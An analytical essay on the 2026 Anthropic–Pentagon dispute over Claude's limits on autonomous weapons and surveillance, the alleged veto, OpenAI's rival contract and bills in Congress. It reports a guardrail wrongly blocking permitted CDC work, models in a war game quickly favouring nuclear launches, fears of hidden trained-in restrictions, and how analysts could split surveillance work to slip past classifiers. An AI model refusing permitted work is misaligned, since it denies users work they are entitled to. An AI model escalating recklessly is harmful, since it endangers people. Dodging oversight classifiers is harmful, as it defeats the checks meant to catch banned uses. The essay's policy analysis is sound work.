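If a model proposes 300 targets and an officer has an hour to approve them, the officer has 12 seconds for each. Anthropic's restriction does not apply, because the officer has the final say. But 12 seconds is hardly enough to check the evidence for a strike, and an officer who approves the list without checking it properly may violate the legal duty to take precautions. In this case the law is stricter than the restriction, at least on paper.

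The directive may not apply, because it covers only weapon systems, and a program that writes target lists on a headquarters computer does not seem much like one. If the Pentagon did treat the program as part of a weapon system, relevant staff would have to be able to audit it and understand how it works. CSIS argues for including this kind of software because the decision to strike increasingly happens there rather than in the drone or missile. CSIS would also include software that "commands" a weapon, which would help cover a later version that sent its targets straight to the drones without waiting for the officer.

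Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, raised the same problem about nuclear weapons. The Pentagon says it will keep a human in the loop on every decision to use them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Dean asked how far AI would influence that human's decision.

A missile defense system may have to fire before anyone can approve the shot. The directive counts such a system as autonomous but exempts it from senior review if an operator supervises it, its targets are equipment, and it protects a staffed base or a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack. It still has to pass testing and a legal review. The exemption might not cover a system that defends a whole city or country, since the directive's word is "installations" and a city is not obviously one.

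Anthropic says it had agreed to missile defense, after Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical missile attack. That fits Amodei's definition of fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", because an operator who can stop the system is still partly in the loop. It fits less well with a ban on any weapon that attacks without a human decision on each target. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have called it lethal autonomous warfare if an interceptor hit a crewed bomber, since that would kill people, while hitting a missile may not.

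How the directive classifies a drone depends heavily on how an officer describes the target. If the officer picks out a particular formation of tanks and the drone chooses which one to hit, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the officer tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of vehicle does not count as a specific group. Anthropic would probably have accepted the semi-autonomous drone, since Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy".

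The rules differ most on the second drone. A commander might legally use it over desert with no civilians nearby, but would find it much harder to justify in a city. The Pentagon could approve it after testing and two reviews. Anthropic's restriction would have barred Claude from the drone in either place, regardless of test results, until the company agreed to change the contract.

Claude might not run on the drone itself. A model that runs in a data center needs a connection, and CSIS notes that jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Claude would be more useful in software that assigns targets to many drones at once, so a ban that covered only software on board the drone would have missed Claude's most likely use.

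### Defensive and offensive weapons

Michael's email of 4 February rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, but the Pentagon's own directive, which his office helps to apply, makes a similar one. Under the directive, a supervised system that protects a base from incoming missiles can skip the senior review, while a drone that hunts for tanks cannot.

Many weapons can do either job, so the directive classifies the intended use. Before formal development and again before fielding, officials must record why a system qualifies for an exemption, and commanders may not use it outside that exemption without specific approval. An armed drone can therefore be exempt when guarding a convoy but need further approval before searching for targets.

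A contract could have followed this approach by allowing Claude to help only with supervised interception. The exception would then not have covered a strike on a launcher that had not yet fired, even if people considered the strike defensive.

OpenAI, another of the Pentagon's main suppliers, also thought the distinction could work in a contract. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would seek to exclude uses "unsuited to cloud deployments", including "autonomous offensive weapons". This was an opening position, and the quoted passage does not define "offensive".

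A better objection for Michael would have been that the Pentagon already has rules on human control of weapons and doesn't need a second set. He came close to saying so in March, when he told Pirate Wires that military policies, safety tests and outside regulators already restricted what the department could do. This objection is fairly persuasive for missile defense, where the directive and Anthropic would mostly have allowed the same things, but much less so for the drone that hunts for tanks, because there the directive allows what Anthropic wanted to ban.

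### Whether current models are reliable enough

Amodei cited no test results when he wrote that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The best-known support from a former officer came from Shanahan the same day. Before founding the Joint AI Center, Shanahan had led Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Google declined to renew its Maven contract in 2018 after employees protested.

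Shanahan wrote that people might expect him to side with the Pentagon, but he was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google. He called the company's red lines "reasonable" and said large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", especially for fully autonomous weapons, O'Brien reports. Shanahan knows military AI well, but he gave no figures to support his opinion, and it applies to the models of February 2026, which newer ones have since surpassed.

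Shanahan's wording also went further than Anthropic's. If language models are not ready for national security settings generally, the Pentagon should worry about the intelligence and planning work that Anthropic was proud of. Not all former officers agreed with him. The military blogger CDR Salamander, for example, sided with Michael.

A nuclear war game at King's College London provides some experimental evidence about models' judgment in a crisis. Versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all quickly favored launching warheads, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper doesn't give the number of games or launches, so its account is evidence of a tendency but doesn't establish a failure rate. The game tested decisions about escalation, not target recognition. A model could be far too willing to use nuclear weapons and still be good at recognizing a tank, or the reverse.

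The war in Ukraine provides more evidence about drones, but mostly about AI other than general language models. CSIS reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. A typical strike by a small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. According to CSIS, nobody has yet fielded a drone that can plan a route, find a target and choose how to strike it entirely by itself, though Russia has come closest with its V2U. But CSIS later writes in the same paper that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim. Either way, success with a narrow recognition system is weak evidence of how a general language model would perform in the same job.

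These sources do not report how often a model like Claude would choose the wrong target under realistic conditions, which is the number that would matter most. The Pentagon's directive does not set a public limit on such errors either. It requires testing against an enemy who adapts, and it calls for designs that reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. Michael's office is responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability. In June, Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies another 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing AI in national security, which suggests that they did not yet have a common way to judge whether a model is reliable enough.

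Testing could also conflict with the Pentagon's wish to change models quickly. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Replacing the model that picks a drone's targets would probably be such a change, so the Pentagon would have to repeat the review, waive it, or keep using an older model.

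## Whether the restrictions gave Anthropic a veto over operations

According to Heck's sworn account, Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner". When Hegseth announced the designation the next day, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael wrote in his memorandum of 2 March that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto".

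A veto is the power to stop something someone else has decided to do. The restrictions ruled out two kinds of use in advance and left the Pentagon free to carry out any operation with other tools, so no operation needed Anthropic's approval. The company would have had something closer to a veto if officers needed its permission case by case, or if it could stop Claude during a mission. The Pentagon has alleged both, and the evidence for the first is better.

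### The missile question

In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, but Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons prohibited that use, would the company refuse to help?

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported two accounts of what Amodei told Michael about missile attacks. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told him that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during an attack, which outraged Michael. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of Anthropic's proposed contract language had let Claude support missile defense. Amodei reportedly repeated the spokesman's point to Hegseth on 24 February.

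Michael had accused Anthropic in his memorandum of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain", without saying when or how. In his sworn declaration of 24 March, he said he meant the meeting of 4 December, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the restrictions. The passage that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes from the declaration does not mention missiles.

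Both sides may be partly right. Anthropic could have offered a standing exception for missile defense and also said that the Pentagon could phone about unforeseen cases. Michael's public comments in March fit this reading fairly well, because he objected to negotiating exceptions one by one. That is a different complaint from saying that Amodei wanted a phone call while missiles were in the air.

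Officials told reporters the story before Anthropic sued, so they did not invent it for the lawsuit. But the Pentagon had Anthropic's drafts, and if one had required a call, the government's lawyers could have cited the clause. Judge Lin found no such requirement in the record.

If Michael remembers the meeting correctly, he had good reason to reject the idea. An officer with 90 seconds to respond has no time to phone Anthropic, and an exception that depends on the company's answer does give it a say in the decision. A senior Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." But a ban that allows exceptions by phone is looser than one that allows no exceptions, so it is odd to treat the offer as an attempt to gain power. The two sides could have dealt with the problem by writing down the exceptions in advance, as Anthropic says it did for missile defense.

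Even under the arrangement Michael described, an officer could have gone ahead without calling Anthropic. Anthropic had no way to block the use, and the Pentagon would have risked a breach-of-contract dispute afterward.

### The question about a military operation

The second piece of evidence is a question that, according to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in a military operation. US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and Palantir reportedly used Claude in the operation. When the employee asked about it afterwards, a senior Palantir executive was alarmed by what seemed to be disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern.

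In his declaration of 17 March, Michael swore that an Anthropic executive had questioned the "propriety" of using Claude in an operation he did not name. Anthropic supplied some of the evidence for his account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, notes that press reports the company had put into the record described it as raising concerns with Palantir about the Maduro raid. Anthropic suggested to the court that the episode was a misunderstanding.

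The exact question is still secret. Judge Lin asked about it at a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) reported live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. James Harlow of the Justice Department replied that the wording was not suitable for the public record. The judge asked whether the executive might only have meant that using Claude was a bad idea in that situation, and Harlow said the record ruled this out. She was not persuaded, and wrote in her August ruling that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, about morality or law, or about something else.

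Most customers would want a supplier to ask whether its product can cope with a task, but a supplier that asks whether a raid was right is judging the customer's decision.

Even on the Pentagon's reading, this was not a veto. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, so neither restriction applied and the contract gave Anthropic no basis to stop it. He did not identify anything the company did to interfere. Amodei told the Pentagon before 27 February that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that situation, and the government does not dispute this.

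The incident is better evidence for a broader worry, that Anthropic might start objecting to uses its contract allowed. Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Harlow went further and argued that no company executive had any right to question how or why the military used a product. That rule is hard to defend, since a supplier that never asks how people use its product will struggle to find out where the product fails. But it was reasonable for the Pentagon to ask Anthropic what the executive had meant, and it should have given Amodei's answer some weight.

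### How the military runs Claude Gov

Whether Anthropic could make Claude stop working depends on how the Pentagon gets the model. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, gives the fullest account in a declaration that the government did not rebut.

Anthropic trains a version of Claude Gov and hands the finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud company that will host the model then test its security and evaluate its behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with baselines and with what people would do. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, although it responds to feedback. The Pentagon decides whether to deploy the model.

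After that, the model does not learn from what users type, and it cannot degrade or change by itself. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, shut the model down or alter it, even with a small update. To change how Claude Gov behaves, the company has to train a new model, which must pass the same tests before it replaces the old one.

Claude's role on these systems was also limited. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. If it had somehow stopped during an operation, staff would have lost a valuable tool for analysis and planning, but missiles in flight would not have been affected.

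Michael's memorandum does not fit these facts. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its redlines. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March he swore it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

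Judge Lin concluded that the claim about interfering with a deployed model was "entirely unfounded". Anthropic could perhaps have cleared it up quickly if the Pentagon had shown the company the memorandum before acting.

The restrictions were therefore only written promises. Anthropic wrote in its April brief that it had never tried to use its policy "to exert authority, control, or command" over a customer, and it could hardly have done so on a classified network. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to profile a million Americans, the company would probably not have known about it or been able to stop it.

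However, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the two uses through safeguards built into its models as well as through the contract. Judge Lin called the usage policy for military work purely contractual, but she also found that Claude Gov kept some of the commercial model's other protections. So it is unclear whether Claude Gov would have done the analyst's work or refused. The Pentagon could have checked this during testing and turned down a model that refused too much.

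### Future versions and the "black box"

Claude can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic deciding to interfere. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a guardrail had unintentionally blocked permitted work. Harlow told Judge Lin that the Pentagon feared the same thing happening when soldiers' and civilians' lives were at risk. The comparison is imperfect because the agency was not using Claude Gov. But it supports a better argument than the one about a remote off switch, because Anthropic supplies each new model and the model's training affects what it will do.

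Two appeals judges in Washington pressed this point at a hearing on 19 May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, to forget about "the kill switch in real time". He said the Pentagon would need a new model within months, and that it would be "totally different from the AI of today". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude a "fundamental black box", meaning that outsiders cannot inspect it to see what it will do. Sharon Swingle, for the government, warned of restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of" and of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

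Dunbar answered that Anthropic could not alter its tools without the military's permission and did not want to second-guess military operations. He said that if the Pentagon didn't trust a model, it could decline to buy it.

His first answer works for a model already in use, but it does not fully address Katsas's point. Anthropic can train the next Claude however it likes, and the Pentagon only decides whether to install it. His second answer is stronger, because a customer that can reject a product is not under the supplier's control. But refusing every new version would leave the military with an aging model while its adversaries adopted newer ones. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court, which ruled for the Pentagon in September, wrote that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

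At the July hearing, Harlow argued that the army can take a rifle apart to check that the maker built it to specification, but cannot do the same with a frontier model such as Claude, and that every new version is a chance to slip in another guardrail. Judge Lin asked whether a shipment of drones might also contain hidden software that made them self-destruct. Harlow replied that the risk was different in kind because AI models are so large and opaque.

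He was right that testing has limits. A model can pass thousands of test prompts and then refuse in a situation that nobody thought to try. Anthropic cannot easily deny this, because Amodei argues against autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that even Claude's makers cannot fully predict its behavior. That unpredictability includes unexpected refusals as well as errors such as shooting the wrong person.

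However, the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael Mongan, another of Anthropic's lawyers, made this point at the hearing, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It also offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a restriction that Anthropic had hidden. The Pentagon's audit of the Anthropic technology it already had seems to have found no wrongdoing, since the government never claimed any.

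The government therefore argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, its executive's question and its statements to the press gave officials reason to doubt what the company would put into a later model. To show that officials already had this doubt during the talks, the government's lawyers cited an email in which Michael mentioned the "threat environment" and the need for trust. Judge Lin found that Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon in that email, not the other way around.

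Mongan replied that a real saboteur would have signed whatever the Pentagon wanted and then done the damage quietly. This is persuasive against the idea of a secret plot, but less so about ordinary training. Anthropic openly teaches Claude a set of values, and a future version could turn out more reluctant to help with military work. That would be a practical problem for the Pentagon even if everyone at the company had acted honestly.

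But removing the two restrictions would not have solved that problem. In a filing that Judge Lin quotes, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, the risk would have been the same even if Amodei had accepted all lawful uses on 27 February. The Pentagon's best argument is about depending on any company that trains its own models, and it gives little support to Hegseth's claim about what Anthropic's contract terms would do. Requiring Anthropic to disclose every restriction it trained into Claude Gov would have addressed the fear more directly than removing the two use restrictions.

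### Losing access in a contract dispute

The restrictions could have given Anthropic some practical power in another way. If Anthropic believed the Pentagon had broken them, it could have stopped supplying new versions of Claude, or accused Palantir or another partner of breaching the policy that partner had accepted. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off on a classified network, but the companies that run the platforms presumably can. A contractor worried about its own agreement with Anthropic might have blocked a disputed use.

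Losing access to Anthropic's tools could have hurt the Pentagon quite badly in early 2026. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported Michael's account of defense leaders realizing that they depended heavily on Anthropic and might lose access. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cited sources who thought it could take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto the classified networks.

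Pressure of this kind would have been much slower than a veto. Lawyers would have had to argue over whether the Pentagon had broken the terms, and the installed model would have kept working in the meantime unless the host removed it. The government could also resist. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

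The transition offer that Anthropic published two days later partly addressed the fear of losing access. A planner might reasonably have wanted more than a blog post, but the two sides could have written the offer into the contract, requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude while they settled any dispute about a particular use. Instead, the Pentagon chose to end the supply, and Harlow told Judge Lin in July that it expected to finish removing the company's products by 30 September.

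## Other ways to set limits: rival companies' contracts and proposed laws

On 27 February, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted all lawful uses but said it had kept both of Anthropic's restrictions and added one of its own. If so, a company could protect the same limits without asking the Pentagon for an exception. Some members of Congress instead began writing bills to limit the department itself, whichever company's model it used.

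### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main terms. The company rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract itself lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes" and adds conditions, most of which refer to existing law or policy.

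OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the models to "independently direct" an autonomous weapon if a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. But neither the law nor the department's Directive 3000.09 expressly requires a person to approve each strike. The contract might therefore allow an autonomous drone that hunts for tanks, if the drone has passed its senior reviews, whereas Anthropic's restriction would have barred it.

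The original surveillance clause had the same weakness. It required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333 when handling private information, and it banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The Pentagon already believed those authorities let it buy Americans' data without a warrant, so the clause would have done little to stop those purchases.

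OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It provides the models only through the cloud, so they run in data centers and not on devices such as drones. Its "safety stack" includes classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says these arrangements let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, whereas Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

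OpenAI says the cloud-only rule prevents fully autonomous weapons because such a weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This argument is good for a drone that has lost its radio link, but weaker for software in a data center that assigns targets to many drones. In that case, only the classifiers and the contract's wording would limit the Pentagon.

Classifiers can also miss banned uses, because a prompt may not reveal where a list of phone locations came from or whether an officer will check a target before anyone fires. An analyst could divide a surveillance project into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI gives no figures for how often its classifiers detect banned uses and does not say whether they block requests or only flag them.

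If the classifiers do block requests, OpenAI has more power over military work than the two restrictions gave Anthropic. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and can update the classifiers, so it could change what the Pentagon can do without renegotiating the contract. A classifier that blocks an officer's request during an operation is closer than a written promise to the veto Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. It is unclear what happens if a classifier blocks something that the all-lawful-uses clause permits.

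The same safeguards might not be acceptable at civilian agencies. A company that sold an agency a model with the company's own filters could breach the General Services Administration's proposed "any lawful" clause for civilian purchases, depending on which of the company's policies count as "discretionary".

OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not widen what the Pentagon may do. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but the ban on directing autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI published only part of the contract, so another clause may settle the question. The question became more pressing in June, when Trump ordered a new version of the directive.

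### The amendment of 2 March

Three days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on surveillance. Under the new language, the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The added text also records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

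The second sentence covers purchased data, the issue over which Anthropic's talks reportedly collapsed on 27 February. The Pentagon agreed in writing with OpenAI to a limit close to one it had refused Anthropic days earlier. The ban also omits the word "mass", so it could protect a single person.

The clause's qualifiers still leave the Pentagon some room to argue. Lawyers for the imaginary office looking for one foreign agent among 8,000 phones near a church could say that the office was deliberately looking for a foreigner and had no intention of monitoring the churchgoers. They could also argue from the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", that the clause bans only what the law already bans. OpenAI could reply, with good reason, that this reading would make the sentence about purchased data nearly pointless.

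OpenAI also says the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This may be the most useful part of the amendment, because those agencies do much of the work that worried Anthropic. But the promise is not in the two sentences of contract language that OpenAI published, and a later agreement could reverse it.

The table compares these terms with what Anthropic sought.

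| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's terms after 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful uses, with conditions |
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Barred, apparently with room for missile defense | Barred where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance barred, even where legal | Intentional domestic surveillance barred, "consistent with applicable laws" |
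| Purchased data | No bulk analysis with Claude | No deliberate tracking or monitoring |
| The NSA and similar agencies | Could use Claude within the two restrictions | Need a new agreement |
| Company's view of military use | None on classified networks | Classifiers and cleared staff |

Anthropic therefore asked for a much firmer limit on weapons, but the two companies' surveillance terms ended up fairly close. OpenAI had apparently wanted a firmer weapons limit too, since Altman had planned to seek an exclusion for "autonomous offensive weapons" that does not appear in the published clauses.

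### Amodei's "safety theater" memo

Amodei attacked the agreement in a message to Anthropic's employees on the night of 27 February. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater* describes a 1,600-word memo in which he called the deal "80% safety theater", meaning that most of its protections were for show. Fortune reported that he also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies".

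He criticized the permission for all lawful uses, which leaves a gray area around domestic surveillance. TechRadar's *Straight up lies* reports that he also doubted OpenAI's talk of a "safety layer" and accused the company of "placating employees". His point about surveillance was sound for the contract OpenAI first signed. But he wrote the memo before the amendment of 2 March, and his criticism was already partly out of date when The Information published the memo on 4 March.

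OpenAI had answered the main arguments on its own page before the memo leaked, in reply to Anthropic's public statement. It argued that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract now made this explicit. It also claimed that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, because other companies had weakened their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

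That is a fair criticism of a policy Anthropic could not monitor. But it does not show that OpenAI's protections work, and OpenAI's contract does not justify its confidence that its models "cannot" power autonomous weapons. Amodei's "80%" is no better supported, since he was guessing about a competitor's safeguards on the day he lost the Pentagon's business. He later apologized for the memo, which had also annoyed some people who sympathized with Anthropic.

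OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms OpenAI had agreed to.

### The other suppliers and the replacement of Claude

On 1 May, after its deals with xAI and OpenAI, the department announced a larger group of agreements for its classified networks. Martin (2026) counted seven companies in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, while DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported eight. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won't be DOD vendor* lists SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

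Michael told the same audience that the whole industry had agreed to serve the department in the same way "except for one". But his list includes Oracle and Amazon, which mainly provide computing power, and Nvidia, which is best known for chips. Their consent is weaker evidence of what a model's developer should accept. Companies can also agree to the same general clause but attach different safeguards, as OpenAI did.

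Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Trump allowed. In mid-March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that US forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition. Some military users thought the full transition could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) reported that, by May, these users had been slow to give up Claude.

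On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models. The work on Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, had moved months earlier. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that Michael said soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

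Michael had a motive to describe the change as a success, because he had led the failed negotiations. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours of work on government systems. The official mostly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, such as its lack of agents and email access, so the remark is weak evidence that the replacement models are worse. Even so, the Pentagon finished the change far sooner than the 18 months some users had feared.

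The replacement also shows that one company's refusal can do little by itself. Anthropic's restrictions applied only to Claude, so they stopped limiting the Pentagon once it replaced Claude. OpenAI's conditions still apply when the department uses ChatGPT, but it can give a task to another company's model if that company's terms are looser.

### The case for leaving the limits to Congress

Amodei and Thayer both thought Congress should settle the question of surveillance, though they disagreed about almost everything else in the dispute. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that clear laws could prevent such power struggles between the military and technology companies.

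A law would answer the complaint that Amodei has no democratic mandate, and it would also cover OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Pentagon could hardly object in principle, since Michael argued that Congress makes the laws and the department obeys them. A law would also fit the Pentagon's standard "all lawful uses" clause, because any use Congress banned would no longer be lawful under any of the department's contracts.

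The main objection to relying on legislation is that Congress moves slowly and may write a weak law, or none. Senators can question the department in the meantime, but a single senator cannot force it to answer. In March, for example, Warren wrote to Hegseth about the analysis of bulk data on US nationals.

In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill closest to Anthropic's position. The *AI Guardrails Act* (Senator Slotkin's office, 2026) would ban three Pentagon uses of AI: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous lethal weapons "without human involvement".

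The bill's surveillance ban is clearer than either company's terms. According to the text from the U.S. Congress, it applies when there is no "individualized, articulable legal basis", "regardless of the origin of the data used". The office in the church example would have no such basis for nearly all of the 8,000 people, and buying their data would not get around the ban. The bill also forbids using AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as attending a church or a rally.

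The bill's weapons ban is looser than the summary suggests. It prohibits lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which is close to the flexible language the Pentagon already uses. The defense secretary could also waive the ban for up to a year at a time in "extraordinary circumstances".

But the waiver sets a standard for when such a weapon is good enough, which Anthropic never did. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the weapon's error rate must not exceed that of trained human operators. In early tests, the Maven software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and only 30 percent of the time in snow. A weapon with those results would not meet the standard. The figures are for an early image-recognition system, though, so they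 do not show how a current language model would perform.

Other senators wrote broader bills:

- Adam Schiff's would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements", and would require tests in places with a realistic civilian presence.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's would add oversight of "high-consequence" uses. Senator Gillibrand's office's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) includes intelligence support for lethal targeting and "homeland-facing surveillance" among them.
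- Mark Kelly's would require commanders to understand the situation in which a weapon operates, and would make the military keep records of targeting decisions.
- Chris Coons and Jack Reed's concentrates on testing and certifying autonomous weapons. It became the main basis for the Senate's defense bill.

### The defense authorization bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, which makes it the most promising route for any of these proposals. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported in March that Schiff was considering that route. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, and the Republican majority accepted much of the Democrats' language on AI. Slotkin had said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that if a proposal was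 in the bill's base text, it would mean both parties agreed.

The committee's text would require the Pentagon to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The bill would put the directive's review process into law and create a record of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also wants the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

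Just Security says the Senate text bans the same three uses as Slotkin's bill but drops her waiver. However, the weapons ban still applies only where human judgment falls below an "appropriate" level, so the Pentagon has less need of a waiver if it can decide that judgment exercised before launch is appropriate. The Arms Control Association also finds the Senate's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. If the final text omits Slotkin's words about where the data comes from, the argument over purchased records could continue.

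The House version is milder. It would set up a system for reporting AI failures and direct the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, criticized the first House draft for not strengthening human control over autonomous weapons (*Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*). The House safeguards that Just Security describes do not include a ban on surveillance.

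On targeting software, however, the House would go further than Anthropic did. It wants the updated directive to cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That would include a model that drafts a target list for an officer to approve, which Anthropic's restriction allowed. Such software is already important in combat. In a sworn statement filed in a lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon's AI chief said Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" during the war with Iran. The official was stressing Grok's military value in a case against its maker, so the statement may overstate Grok's contribution.

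By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate version under discussion was still the committee's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. None of the provisions was law then. The two chambers normally negotiate a compromise and vote on it in December or January, so the AI sections could change or disappear.

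### Who can change and enforce each limit

| Route | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The company and the Pentagon together | The company, if it learns of a breach | One company's model |
| Technical safeguard | The company, unless its contract prevents this | The company, for uses its software can detect | One company's model, where the safeguard runs |
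| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Congress, inspectors general and courts | Every model the Pentagon uses |

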